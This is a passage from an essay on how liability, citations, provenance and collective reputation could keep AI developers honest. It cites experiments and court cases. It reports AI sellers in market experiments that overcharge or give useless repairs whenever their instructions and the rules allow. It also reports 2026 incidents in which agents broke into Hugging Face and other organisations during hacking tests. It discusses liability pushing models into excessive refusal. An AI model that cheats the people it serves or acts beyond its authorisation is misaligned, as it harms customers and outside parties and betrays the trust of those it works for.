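Suppose a model gains one point of approval for every citation that users leave unopened, and users open four in 100. A hundred bad citations then gain the model 96 points, and users discover four of them. Careless citing raises the model's approval overall unless the model loses more than 24 points for each discovery. If users open only one citation in 100, that threshold rises to 99 points. Few users are likely to react that strongly to a bad link, so both careful and careless models will add plenty of citations, and users won't be able to judge quality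 by counting them.

Users would then be worse off than with no citations if the links made them trust answers they would otherwise have checked another way.

### Checking a few citations

A user can find a bad citation without opening every link. Suppose an answer has eight citations and two are bad. If she checks two at random, the chance that both are good is 6/8 × 5/7, or about 54 per cent, so she finds at least one bad citation about 46 per cent of the time.

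| Citations checked out of 8 | Chance of finding a bad one if 2 are bad | Chance if 4 are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 46% | 79% |
| 3 | 64% | 93% |
| 4 | 79% | 99% |
| 6 | 96% | 100% |

If half of the citations are bad, as in several of Onweller and colleagues' results, a reader who checks two will usually find a bad one. If two in eight are bad, she has to check four to have the same chance. At three minutes each, four checks take 12 minutes, which is longer than many people would need to look up the answer without a chatbot.

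Two good citations are also weak evidence that the rest are good. Suppose half of all answers have two bad citations in eight and the other half have none. If a user checks two citations at random and both are good, the chance that the answer contains bad ones falls only from 50 to 35 per cent. If she is going to act on one claim, such as the advice to take paracetamol, she can usually do better by opening only the link for that claim.

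As with other errors, a few users can be enough to catch bad citations if they pool their reports. Suppose a million users each receive an answer with eight citations, two of them bad. If one user in 100 checks two of the citations at random, about 4,600 users will find a bad one. Their reports are worth collecting because anyone can confirm them by opening the link and reading the page.

### Signed records of origin

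Provenance is a record of where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. The best-known standard for such records is C2PA, developed by a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It is used mainly for images, video and audio.

A camera that follows the standard gives each photo a record of details such as which device took it and when. The camera also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the photo changes, and signs the record with a secret digital key. An editing program can add its own signed entry recording that someone cropped or brightened the photo. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and check the signatures. If someone has altered the photo without adding an entry, the hash no longer matches.

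A valid record proves that the file hasn't changed since the last signature and that the holder of a particular key vouched for its history. It doesn't prove that the content is true. A camera will sign a photo of a staged scene or of a screen showing a fake, and a newspaper can sign an article full of errors. A missing record proves little, because many devices don't create one and many websites remove it from uploaded files.

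A developer could sign its model's answers in the same way and record the date, the model's name and the pages it retrieved. The tenant could then prove in a dispute what the chatbot had told her about her lease. She would still have only the developer's word that the named model wrote the answer, and the record would not show whether the answer was right.

A list of the pages a research agent retrieved is not enough to check its answer, because a reader would still have to work out which page was supposed to support which claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that agents link every key claim to the specific evidence for it and point out where sources contradict one another. This would make checking easier, though someone would still have to confirm that the links were correct.

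Simpler labels, which only identify content as made by AI, are already fairly common. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that an average of 24 per cent of people surveyed in nine countries had seen one in the past week. Readers can learn about an article's origin from such a label, but not about its accuracy.

### Misleading answers with good citations

An answer can mislead through selective quotation even when every citation supports its claim. For example, a model might write that pain fell by 30 per cent in patients who took a new drug, and cite a trial report that contains this figure. If the report's next sentence gives a fall of 28 per cent for patients who took a placebo, the claim is supported but makes the drug seem more effective than the trial found. To notice this, a checker has to consider the whole source, which takes much longer than finding one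 sentence.

Some conclusions don't appear in any single source. In the ibuprofen example, one page might say that ibuprofen raises blood pressure and another that paracetamol relieves pain. Both facts are correct, but advising someone with high blood pressure to take paracetamol instead depends on a comparison that neither page makes, and regular high doses of paracetamol can raise blood pressure too. A strict checker would reject all such conclusions, including the sound ones that make a research agent worth using, while a lenient one would also accept the bad ones.

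The source may itself be the work of an AI model. If one model invents a fact and a website publishes it, another model can then cite a real source that supports the false claim. Two such websites can look like independent confirmation although both repeat the same mistake. A provenance record could reveal this, but a publisher that wants to pass off AI articles as its own reporting can leave the record out.

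### Invented cases in court

Hardly anyone checks citations, but court filings are an exception. When a lawyer cites an earlier case, the opposing lawyer is paid to find weaknesses in the argument, can look the case up in minutes, and gains a great deal if it doesn't exist. The judge may check it too.

Rao and colleagues mention the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. A passenger sued Avianca over an injury on a flight, and his lawyer used ChatGPT to find earlier cases. Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find several of the cases. The judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce copies, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had also made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

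In this case, someone with a reason to check looked for the sources and reported that they didn't exist, and a judge imposed a penalty. These steps are missing from ordinary use.

Even in court, this works best when the cited case doesn't exist. If a model cites a real case but misstates what the judge decided, the opponent has to read the judgment to catch the error, and lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a judgment means. Most legal questions people ask chatbots never reach a court. If the tenant's chatbot invents a case and she gives up her claim because of it, her landlord has no reason to look it up. And as in the MyPillow case, the court in *Mata v. Avianca* fined the lawyers, not the AI's developer.

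## Liability and warranties

Courts could also make developers pay for harm caused by their models' falsehoods. Scores, certificates and citations work by helping users choose a better model or reject a bad answer, but liability can work even if users never learn to tell models apart. In the example at the start, dishonesty saves a developer 15 dollars a month per user. If it also led to average damages of more than 15 dollars a month per user, dishonesty would be less profitable than honesty, even if users paid the same price for both models.

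### How large damages have to be

Suppose dishonesty brings a developer an extra *g*, and with probability *d* someone proves it in court and the developer has to pay damages *D*. Dishonesty loses money on average when

*d* × *D* > *g*.

With a gain of 100 and a 2 per cent chance of getting caught, damages must reach 100 ÷ 0.02 = 5,000 to cancel the gain. The required damages would be 200 if the chance were 50 per cent, and 100,000 if it were one in 1,000.

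The reputation condition also depends on detection, but under it the developer can lose only its future premium. A court can order the developer to pay more than that, so high damages can make up for a low *d*, up to the limit of what the developer can afford. If the gain were 100 million dollars, damages would have to be 5 billion, and a start-up with 200 million in the bank would go bankrupt before paying most of that.

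Courts usually award a claimant only what that claimant lost. If a model's dishonesty costs each of 50 users 100 dollars and only one of them sues and wins, the developer pays 100 dollars for 5,000 dollars of harm. Punitive damages and class actions, in which many users claim together, can narrow this gap in countries that allow them, but only if someone discovers the falsehood.

Courts, like users, may blame an honest developer for a mistake. If this happens with probability *f*, the condition becomes (*d* − *f*) × *D* > *g*. With *d* at 2 per cent and *f* at 1 per cent, damages must reach 10,000, and an honest developer would pay 100 on average.

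### Liability in a laboratory market

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) compared liability with three other remedies in an experiment with 936 students. Groups of four sellers and four customers played 16 rounds. In every round, a customer had a big or small problem with equal probability, and only the seller could tell which. A cheap repair cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. A repair that worked was worth 10 to the customer and one that failed was worth nothing, but the customer had to pay either way. Players who didn't trade got 1.6.

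The researchers switched four features on and off in every combination, which produced 16 versions of the market:

- With liability, the seller had to fix the problem, but could still charge for the expensive repair after doing the cheap one.
- With verifiability, customers could see which repair they had received, so the seller had to charge the right price for it. They still didn't know which one they had needed.
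- With reputation, customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- With competition, customers could choose among the four sellers.

The table shows what happened with none of these features and with each one alone.

| Feature | Customers who traded | Share of possible gains from trade achieved | Big problems that got the cheap repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
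| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible |

Reputation attracted more customers, but sellers left big problems unsolved about as often as before, and the increase in gains was not statistically significant. With no safeguards, customers earned 1.00 per round on average and would have earned more by not trading. With liability they earned 2.12, although they paid slightly higher prices and sellers still overcharged in about three quarters of the cases where they could.

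Sellers' reputations were based on little information. Customers knew only their own history, and those with small problems couldn't tell whether the seller would have cheated them on a big one. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which buyers always discovered cheating and reputation had a much larger effect.

The comparison favours liability because the rules of the game removed the option of leaving a big problem unsolved. No customer had to notice anything, hire a lawyer or prove a case. In terms of the deterrence condition, *d* was 1 and no seller could afford the damages. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability, under which a seller pays for a bad result even if it was careful, is hard to impose in real markets. A court can't easily tell whether a patient is still in pain, and the result often also depends on what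 the customer did. An AI developer could similarly argue that the user had asked a vague question or left out an important fact.

### AI sellers and AI customers

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei 2025) tested a single-round version of the same market with human customers and either human or AI sellers. The AI sellers were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, instructed to earn as much as possible.

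Without any rules, 66 per cent of customers approached a human seller, but only 44 to 50 per cent approached an AI one, depending on what data the AI had seen. Customers were right to be warier of the AI, which always did the cheap repair and charged for the expensive one, whereas only 15 to 20 per cent of human sellers chose to overcharge. With liability, customers approached human and AI sellers about equally often, at 77 or 78 per cent.

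Liability protected customers from useless repairs but not from high prices. In two of the three versions with AI sellers, the AI earned more than twice as much as human sellers did under liability, and customers earned about a quarter less. In the third, the AI had seen data from simulated markets and charged less, so customers did better than with human sellers.

Erlei also tested a possible substitute for liability. Human sellers could hand their decisions to an AI and choose its goal, such as maximising the seller's earnings or the joint earnings of seller and customer. In markets without other rules, showing customers these goals raised the share who approached a seller from 66 to 80 per cent, and the share who went to AI sellers aiming for joint earnings from 20 to 58 per cent. Total income rose from 52 to 74 per cent of the maximum, a gain of about 20 percentage points, compared with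 Erlei's figure of 35 for liability. However, the experiment guaranteed that the displayed goals were real, and users have no such guarantee when a developer describes its model's goals.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), copies of GPT-5.1 played both sellers and customers in 600 single-round markets, each with no rules, a verifiability rule or a liability rule. Sellers with no stated goal, or told to maximise their own earnings, planned to cheat whenever the rules let them. No customer approached these sellers in markets without rules, but every customer did under liability, where the sellers still overcharged.

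Erlei and Meub also ran markets that lasted 16 rounds, without liability. Prices fell, and almost all customers were trading by the fourth round, but selfish sellers still gave big problems the cheap repair nearly every time. When neither side faced any other rules, letting customers recognise sellers lowered the total earnings of selfish sellers' customers from 160 dollars to 55, but raised those of customers whose sellers had no stated goal from 103 dollars to 184.

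As in the human experiments, liability brought customers into the market in these simulations, and customers who knew only their own history did little to make sellers honest. The AI sellers were more extreme than people, cheating almost always or almost never depending on their instructions. A single seller also tended to get most of the customers.

Simulated agents can't show how people would behave in their place. Most human customers in Erlei's experiment approached human sellers even without any rules, and on average they gained from doing so. The simulations also didn't test weak enforcement, because they too made it impossible for a liable seller to leave a problem unsolved. And the 2011 experiment may have been in GPT-5.1's training text, in which case the model's choices partly reflect what economists have written about such markets.

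### Staking money on a claim

Sellers can also accept liability voluntarily. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a draft paper, proposes that online sellers back the claims in their advertisements with a stake held in escrow. The advertisement carries a label disclosing the stake. A buyer who thinks the claim is false can pay a small fee to challenge it. If a jury of other users agrees, the buyer gets the stake.

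An honest seller expects to get the stake back, while a liar risks losing it. In the paper's experiment, a good product cost 6 to make and a bad one cost 2. All sellers claimed their product was good and charged 10 without a warrant or 12 with one. The stake for a warrant was 8.

| Seller | Profit without a warrant | Profit with a warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 6 |
| Dishonest | 8 | 2 after a successful challenge, 10 otherwise |

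The warrant raises the honest seller's profit by 2 and lowers a liar's profit by 6 if the liar loses a challenge. If buyers successfully challenge a false claim with probability *d*, the liar earns 10 − 8*d* on average, which is less than the honest seller's 6 only if *d* exceeds one half. If *d* were 2 per cent, the stake would have to exceed 4 ÷ 0.02 = 200 to deter lying, on a product that sells for 12. This is the deterrence condition again, with the stake as the damages and the 4 saved in production as the gain. The liar can also sell without a warrant and earn 8, so warrants work only if buyers avoid products that lack them.

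In the experiment, 250 people in the United States acted as buyers. Half shopped in a market with ratings and half in one with both ratings and warrants. In each of seven rounds they could buy up to three of seven products from automated sellers, some honest and some not. The sellers played 5,208 rounds in all.

A warrant raised a product's sales by about 0.31 units per round, while a one-unit improvement in the seller's rating raised them by about 0.16. The draft concludes that warrants are nearly twice as effective as reputation, but this comparison depends on treating a warrant as equivalent to one unit of rating. Products with a warrant first sold about three rounds sooner than those without one in the same market.

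However, total sales were 11.4 per cent lower in the market with warrants, and buyers were worse off. Products with warrants cost more, but buyers had no extra money to spend, and some wasted fees on challenging true claims. The draft also reports fewer false claims in this market but notes that the result still needs statistical testing. Since the sellers were programs with fixed strategies, the experiment is better evidence that buyers value warrants than that warrants make sellers honest. It also used a perfect judge instead of a jury, and buyers learned the true quality of everything they bought, which users of credence goods do not.

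An AI developer could offer warrants on claims that are easy to check, such as whether a cited page contains a particular figure. Suppose it charged 10 cents extra for a warranted answer and agreed to pay 10 dollars if a user found an error. If users caught every error, the developer would profit only by warranting answers with less than a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, so users could identify the safest answers by their warrants. If users caught one error in ten, it could profitably warrant answers with up to a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. A warrant that the model believes what it says would be worth very little, because no jury could settle a challenge to it.

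### The law on false AI answers

Defamation law has an advantage over most other remedies because the victim can easily check the claim. Someone who reads in a chatbot's answer that she committed a crime knows at once whether it is true, though winning in court is harder. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and the answer wrongly described the suit as accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim and didn't publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It held that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and his own doubts, and that Walters had not shown negligence and had no damages to recover.

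By checking the accusation, the journalist exposed it as false and prevented the harm that might have supported a claim. If the journalist had believed ChatGPT and repeated the accusation in private, Walters might have suffered more and never found out why.

A customer did win in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, contrary to the airline's policy. The answer linked to a page with the correct rule. Air Canada argued that he should have read it, but the tribunal said customers don't have to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. If only one misled customer in 50 made such a claim, the airline would pay an average of 13 dollars for each customer it misled.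 As in the cases about invented citations, the business that used the AI had to pay, not the developer of the model.

Developers also limit their liability by contract. In its December 2024 terms of use for users outside Europe, OpenAI warned that answers may be wrong and capped its liability at the greater of 100 dollars or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. For someone paying 20 dollars a month, the cap would be 240 dollars, so at a detection probability of 2 per cent the expected cost would be less than 5 dollars per user. Courts don't always enforce such limits, especially against consumers, but a cap can still discourage people from suing.

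The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove a claim. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

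The EU's revised product liability directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and a claimant doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. A developer can't exclude this liability in its terms of use, and a court can presume that a product is defective if technical complexity makes the defect too hard to prove. But the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, not purely financial loss. A tenant who loses money because a chatbot misread her lease would need to rely on other law.

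It is less clear whether a false answer about health would count as a product defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court ruled, under the old directive, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also says that information is not a product. A developer could argue that its model's answers are information, but an injured user could reply that the defect is in the software that produced them.

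In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promised to protect business customers from copyright claims, but not from claims over wrong answers. An insurance policy launched in 2025 by the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London comes closer to covering wrong answers, because it covers losses that businesses suffer when an AI tool performs worse than expected. An insurer that pays for errors has good reason to measure them and to charge less to cover a reliable model, so it could do some of an independent evaluator's work.

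### Whether liability makes models too cautious

A common objection to liability is that it would make models refuse questions or bury their answers in warnings. Dulleck and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in medicine. If patients can sue over insufficient treatment and doctors can't be sure of a diagnosis, doctors have an incentive to treat too much. Liability might similarly lead a chatbot to tell everyone with a headache to go to hospital.

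The objection is strongest when a developer pays the full cost of wrong answers but earns little from right ones. Suppose a right answer is worth 5 dollars to a user and a wrong one costs her 45. She benefits on average if the model is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. If the developer earns 1 dollar from a right answer and pays 45 for a wrong one, it should let the model answer only when that probability is above 45/46, or about 98 per cent. The model would then refuse questions it had a 95 per cent chance of getting right, although the user would want an answer.

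Imperfect detection has the opposite effect. If only one wrong answer in 50 led to a successful claim, the developer would pay 90 cents per wrong answer on average and would do best to have the model answer whenever it was more than 47 per cent likely to be right. Liability could therefore make models answer too rarely where errors are obvious, while they would still answer too often where errors are hard to find. Higher damages would correct the second problem, but a court would need a reasonable estimate of the detection probability to set them.

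Users notice a refusal immediately but may never notice a falsehood. A developer whose model refuses too much will therefore get complaints and lose customers, which discourages excessive caution. This pressure is weaker if every developer faces the same liability and becomes cautious at the same time.

More hedging would also help if it appeared in the right places, since most of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* had none. Putting "this model can make mistakes" under every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Courts that accept such a warning as a defence give developers an easy way to avoid liability without improving anything. If courts gave credit only for doubts about the particular answer, developers would have a reason to train models to express those doubts accurately.

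Another reply is to make developers liable only for negligence, much as Evans and colleagues propose for their adjudicator. A developer would then not need to refuse every question that carried some risk. But the user would have to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer would hold most of the evidence, including the tests it ran and the results it ignored.

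## When one developer's scandal costs all of them trust

A court orders only the developer it finds at fault to pay for a falsehood, but users may trust every developer less because of it. Someone who reads that ChatGPT invented a court case may conclude that chatbots invent court cases, and trust Claude less too. Economists use the term "collective reputation" for a single opinion that buyers hold of a group of sellers and apply to each member. A collective reputation weakens a developer's incentive to be honest, because the developer bears only part of the distrust its own scandals cause and also loses trust when its rivals have scandals.

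### How a group keeps a bad name

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) was a first attempt to model collective reputation. In the model, buyers know which group a seller belongs to but only some of what that seller has done. If they knew each seller's full history, they would learn nothing more from the group's record, and if they knew none of it, no seller would have a reason to protect the group's name. Collective reputation matters between these extremes, which is where most AI users are. They have heard a few stories about chatbots and may not remember which chatbot each story was about.

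Tirole (1993) worked out the details in an earlier version, using corruption as the main example. Some sellers in the model are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest cheat when it is profitable. Each year some sellers leave and newcomers replace them. A buyer may learn that a seller has cheated before, but can't tell a newcomer from an established seller whose cheating went undetected.

A single bad year can ruin such a market for good, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 40 per cent of sellers are always honest, 10 per cent always cheat and 50 per cent are opportunists. A tenth of all sellers leave each year. If a seller has ever cheated, each new buyer has a 50 per cent chance of knowing. Buyers trust a seller with a clean record if they are at least 80 per cent sure he will be honest, and a trusted seller earns 10 a year more than a distrusted one. Cheating brings in an extra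 3.5 a year, and sellers value a payment due next year at 85 per cent of one made today.

As long as the opportunists don't cheat, 94 per cent of the sellers with clean records are honest, so buyers trust them. An opportunist who began to cheat every year would gain 3.5 a year, worth about 23 today. But from next year he would also lose 5 a year on average through exposure, a loss worth about 28 today, so he doesn't cheat.

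Suppose that for one year the temptation is so great that every opportunist cheats. Their records are then already at risk, and in this version of the model further cheating doesn't make exposure more likely, so they keep cheating. Even if every newcomer were honest, only 62 per cent of sellers with clean records would be honest the next year, and the figure would not pass 80 until the eighth year. A newcomer therefore faces seven years of distrust however he behaves. Cheating is still worth 23 to him, while any loss from exposure would start only in the eighth year and is worth only about 11 today. He cheats, and so does every later newcomer. Tirole writes that they suffer from the "original sin of their elders long after the latter are gone".

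A short crackdown doesn't repair the damage. If the authorities prevented all cheating for one year, newcomers would still face six more years of distrust and would start to cheat as soon as the crackdown ended. With these numbers, the crackdown would have to last at least five years.

The sellers in Tirole's model are numerous and more or less anonymous, whereas there are only a few large AI developers, and a user who cares can find out which of them was responsible for a scandal. A developer can also hope to win back users with its next AI model, so it still has something to lose after being exposed. A permanent collapse of trust therefore seems unlikely. But users could still distrust a developer founded after a scandal, even though it had no part in it.

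### How much of its own reputation a developer keeps

A simpler model shows what collective reputation does to incentives. Suppose there are *n* developers, each with a record for honesty, and users judge a developer partly by its own record and partly by the average:

trust = (1 − *s*) × own record + *s* × average record.

The weight *s* measures how much users judge each developer by the average record of all *n* developers. If a developer improves its own record by one point, the average rises by 1/*n*, so users' trust in that developer rises by (1 − *s*) + *s*/*n*. If a rival's record falls by one point, users' trust in the developer falls by *s*/*n*, even if its own record hasn't changed.

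With six developers and *s* = 0.8, a developer keeps 0.2 + 0.13, or one third, of the trust that its honesty earns. A scandal at a rival reduces trust in the developer by 0.13 times the scandal's size. The developer that caused the scandal bears a third of the total damage, and the other five share the rest.

| Weight on the group (*s*) | Share of its own gain or loss a developer keeps | Share of a scandal's damage each rival bears |
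|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

In the last row users can't distinguish between developers at all, as in Akerlof's car market.

Reputation deters dishonesty much less when a developer bears only a third of the damage from its own scandal. In the earlier example, the reputation premium was enough to keep a developer honest if the probability of detection was at least one third a year. If exposure costs the developer only a third of that premium, detection would have to be certain each year.

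Users probably don't weight all developers equally, since many people have used ChatGPT and nothing else. Suppose OpenAI's record makes up half of the average, and the other five developers' records make up a tenth each. With *s* still at 0.8, a scandal at OpenAI lowers trust in OpenAI by 0.6 of the scandal's size and trust in each rival by 0.4. A scandal at one of the smaller developers lowers trust in that developer by 0.28 of the scandal's size and trust in each of the others by 0.08. The market leader therefore loses more trust from its own scandal than a small developer would from one of the same size, but the leader's scandal also does far more damage to each rival.

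### German cars and Chinese milk

In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, studied how the scandal affected the other German carmakers. They compared market changes for these firms with those for firms from other countries, and estimated how much buyers were willing to pay for each car. Buyers' valuation of the other German firms' cars fell by an average of 2,057 dollars, which reduced the firms' annual sales by 34.6 per cent.

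That is a very large effect for firms that regulators had not accused, but some of the buyers' suspicion may have been sensible. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes cars, agreed to pay about 1.5 billion dollars to settle American claims that its diesels had cheating software too. Buyers who guessed in 2015 that other German carmakers might be cheating were judging the group by one member. The sales figures can't separate this inference from prejudice against German cars, but an honest German carmaker would have lost sales in either case.

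The Chinese milk scandal of 2008 is better evidence on this point, because inspectors checked which firms were guilty. Milk suppliers had added melamine, an industrial chemical that makes watered-down milk appear to contain more protein in a standard test. Many thousands of infants fell ill and several died. *Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2019) tracks Chinese dairy exporters using company-level export data and the official inspection reports. Contaminated firms' export revenue fell by 84 per cent relative to the trend in Chinese industry. The effect on firms without contaminated products was 64 per cent as large, or a loss of about 54 per cent if both effects are measured as percentages of revenue.

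Firms that had passed a government inspection did no better than uninspected firms, which is bad news for any AI developer that plans to rely on a certificate after a scandal. Foreign buyers may have distrusted the inspections because the culprits had already fooled a quality test, or they may never have heard the results. Chinese news reports usually printed the full list of contaminated firms, but foreign reports usually didn't.

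Bai and colleagues found that the spillover was smaller in countries where people were better informed about who was involved. New exporters suffered more than established ones, presumably because buyers had less of a record to judge them by. In the simple model, *s* would be lower for an established firm than for a new one. (These percentages come from the working paper. The abstract of the published article, Bai, Gazze and Wang (2022), says only that the spillovers were "sizable".)

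Sixth Tone reports that Beijing Sanyuan Foods absorbed Sanlu, the best-known culprit, after the scandal, and that the number of Chinese dairy companies fell by almost a quarter between 2008 and 2016. Yet Chinese parents kept buying foreign milk powder, and imports had reached about 60 per cent of sales by the end of 2013. Rising incomes probably explain some of that increase, but it fits Tirole's claim that a bad reputation can outlast the firm that earned it. Volkswagen, by contrast, stayed in business, and by 2017 its own brands were gaining market share in the United States again.

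### When rivals gain instead

A scandal can also help competitors, because some customers who leave the guilty firm switch to them. Suppose six developers have 100 users each and one of them has a scandal. It loses 30 users, of whom 20 move to the five rivals, four to each, and 10 give up on AI altogether. But some of the rivals' own users will also start to distrust AI. If a rival loses more than four of its original 100 users, it ends up with fewer users than before the scandal.

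If there were only one rival, it would gain all 20 users who switched, and it would lose users overall only if distrust drove away more than 20 of its own 100. The more rivals there are, the fewer switching users each one gains on average, while distrust still affects every rival's users.

The effect on other developers also depends on users' alternatives. An American who no longer trusted Volkswagen could avoid German carmakers altogether by buying a Toyota. Someone who no longer trusts ChatGPT can avoid AI by using an ordinary search engine or asking a professional. A search engine can easily answer a question about a film, but asking a lawyer about a lease is expensive, so people with legal questions may be more likely to try another chatbot.

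Rivals are also safer if the scandal seems peculiar to one firm. Roehm and Tybout (2006), as summarised in *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), found that a scandal spreads to other brands when the guilty brand is typical of its category or when the fault concerns something typical of that category. A scandal about Burger King's hamburger meat, for example, could make people think less of Wendy's. By this standard, a story about ChatGPT inventing facts is very likely to damage trust in other chatbots, because ChatGPT is the typical chatbot and inventing facts is the typical fault. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was more clearly OpenAI's own mistake, so a user could blame it on one bad release and try another company's model.

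### Judging all AI by one system

Longoni and colleagues tested whether people generalise more from AI failures than from human ones. They ran 13 experiments with 3,724 people, nearly all about government services. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly home care was cut from 56 hours to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or a person) doing the same work in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The ratings averaged 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

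The difference appeared again among people who had trained or worked in computing. In another experiment, people who scored higher on a quiz about AI and algorithms showed no sign of generalising less. Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to how similar people think the members of a group are. Participants rated algorithms as much more similar to one another than they rated people doing the same job.

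To test this explanation, the researchers told some participants that the algorithms (or people) doing this work in different places probably had little in common.

| What participants read | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|
| The failure only | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The failure, and that the group is varied | 4.64 | 4.45 |

With the extra information, the difference almost disappeared. This supports the explanation, although the message came close to telling participants not to generalise. An AI developer would find it much harder to persuade users with the same message, because users would know the developer had an interest in saying it. In a different experiment, the effect disappeared when a human oversaw the algorithm's decisions.

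The ratings also affected what people said they would do. Participants who had read about mistakes made by either an algorithm or a person were asked how willing they would be to apply for benefits in another state that used the same kind of decision-maker. Those who had read about an algorithm's mistakes were less willing to apply.

One of the extra experiments is especially relevant to AI developers because it compared algorithms with brands. After one failed, participants rated how likely another was to fail at an average of 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. They mostly assumed that people had made the brand's decisions. If an AI developer's model lies to a user, people may see a failure of AI and distrust every model, but if the developer's managers hide a bad test result, people may see a failure of managers and blame only the company.

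All these experiments compared algorithms with people, and the main ones lacked a control group that read about no failure. They therefore show that an algorithm loses more trust than a person does when another of its kind fails, but not how much trust it loses. The algorithms were also simple decision systems that most participants had never used. People who talk to a chatbot every day have their own experience to judge it by, which should lower *s*.

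*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether one assistant's immoral behavior changes how people see other assistants. In the first experiment, 720 people read about either a chatbot or a human assistant that behaved immorally. They thought worse of that assistant and also of chatbots or human assistants in general, and the spillover was about the same in both cases. In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and the spillover persisted for the AI but not for the human.

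Giving the human a name made participants treat that person as an individual, but naming the AI did not have the same effect. If this result holds outside the laboratory, calling a model Claude or Gemini may do little to protect it from a scandal at OpenAI. However, the experiment used names unfamiliar to participants, and a brand that has been advertised for years might offer more protection.

### The incidents of 2026

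The summer of 2026 provided something like a natural test of this effect. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. In September, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed American government websites, the Associated Press reported.

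Meta and Google acted more cautiously in the same period. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model. Someone who saw only the headlines might have taken both steps as further signs that AI was out of control, though neither was itself a scandal.

If users judge developers together, these events should have reduced trust in all of them, including those that had done nothing wrong. This is hard to test with OpenAI and Anthropic because each had incidents of its own. A fall in trust in Anthropic after July could be a spillover from OpenAI or a response to what Anthropic had disclosed. The same problem arises with Volkswagen and Daimler.

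Revenue is a poor measure of trust, because businesses sign contracts months ahead and a programmer who finds the agents alarming may still need them for her work. Sales figures give no sign that customers are abandoning AI in general, and press reports suggest that OpenAI's revenue kept growing after July, but use can rise while trust is low or falling. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, for example, found that more people were getting news from chatbots, although trust in them remained low.

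A better test would measure the same people's trust in each developer before and after July. If trust in a developer with no incident also fell, and fell most among people who couldn't say which company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, that would be strong evidence of a collective reputation. That pattern would match what Bai and colleagues found among foreign buyers of Chinese milk.

The incidents are also an imperfect test of trust in AI's honesty. They mainly involved agents acting without authorisation, and most of the victims were outside organisations. The attack on Hugging Face does not imply that a chatbot will misinform a tenant about her lease. By Roehm and Tybout's reasoning, people should generalise less from a fault that has little to do with how they use the product. The defects that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra were closer to dishonesty, but the company found them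 before users did.

Regulators may also treat developers as a group. Reuters reported on 30 September that America's Federal Trade Commission had opened an industry-wide probe into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reports that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it may not have been a response to the attack.

### Shared standards

Firms that share a reputation have a reason to police one another. The chemical industry is the best-studied example. In 1984, a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. At the end of the 1980s, the industry's American trade association introduced Responsible Care, a set of principles and practices on safety and pollution that its members had to adopt.

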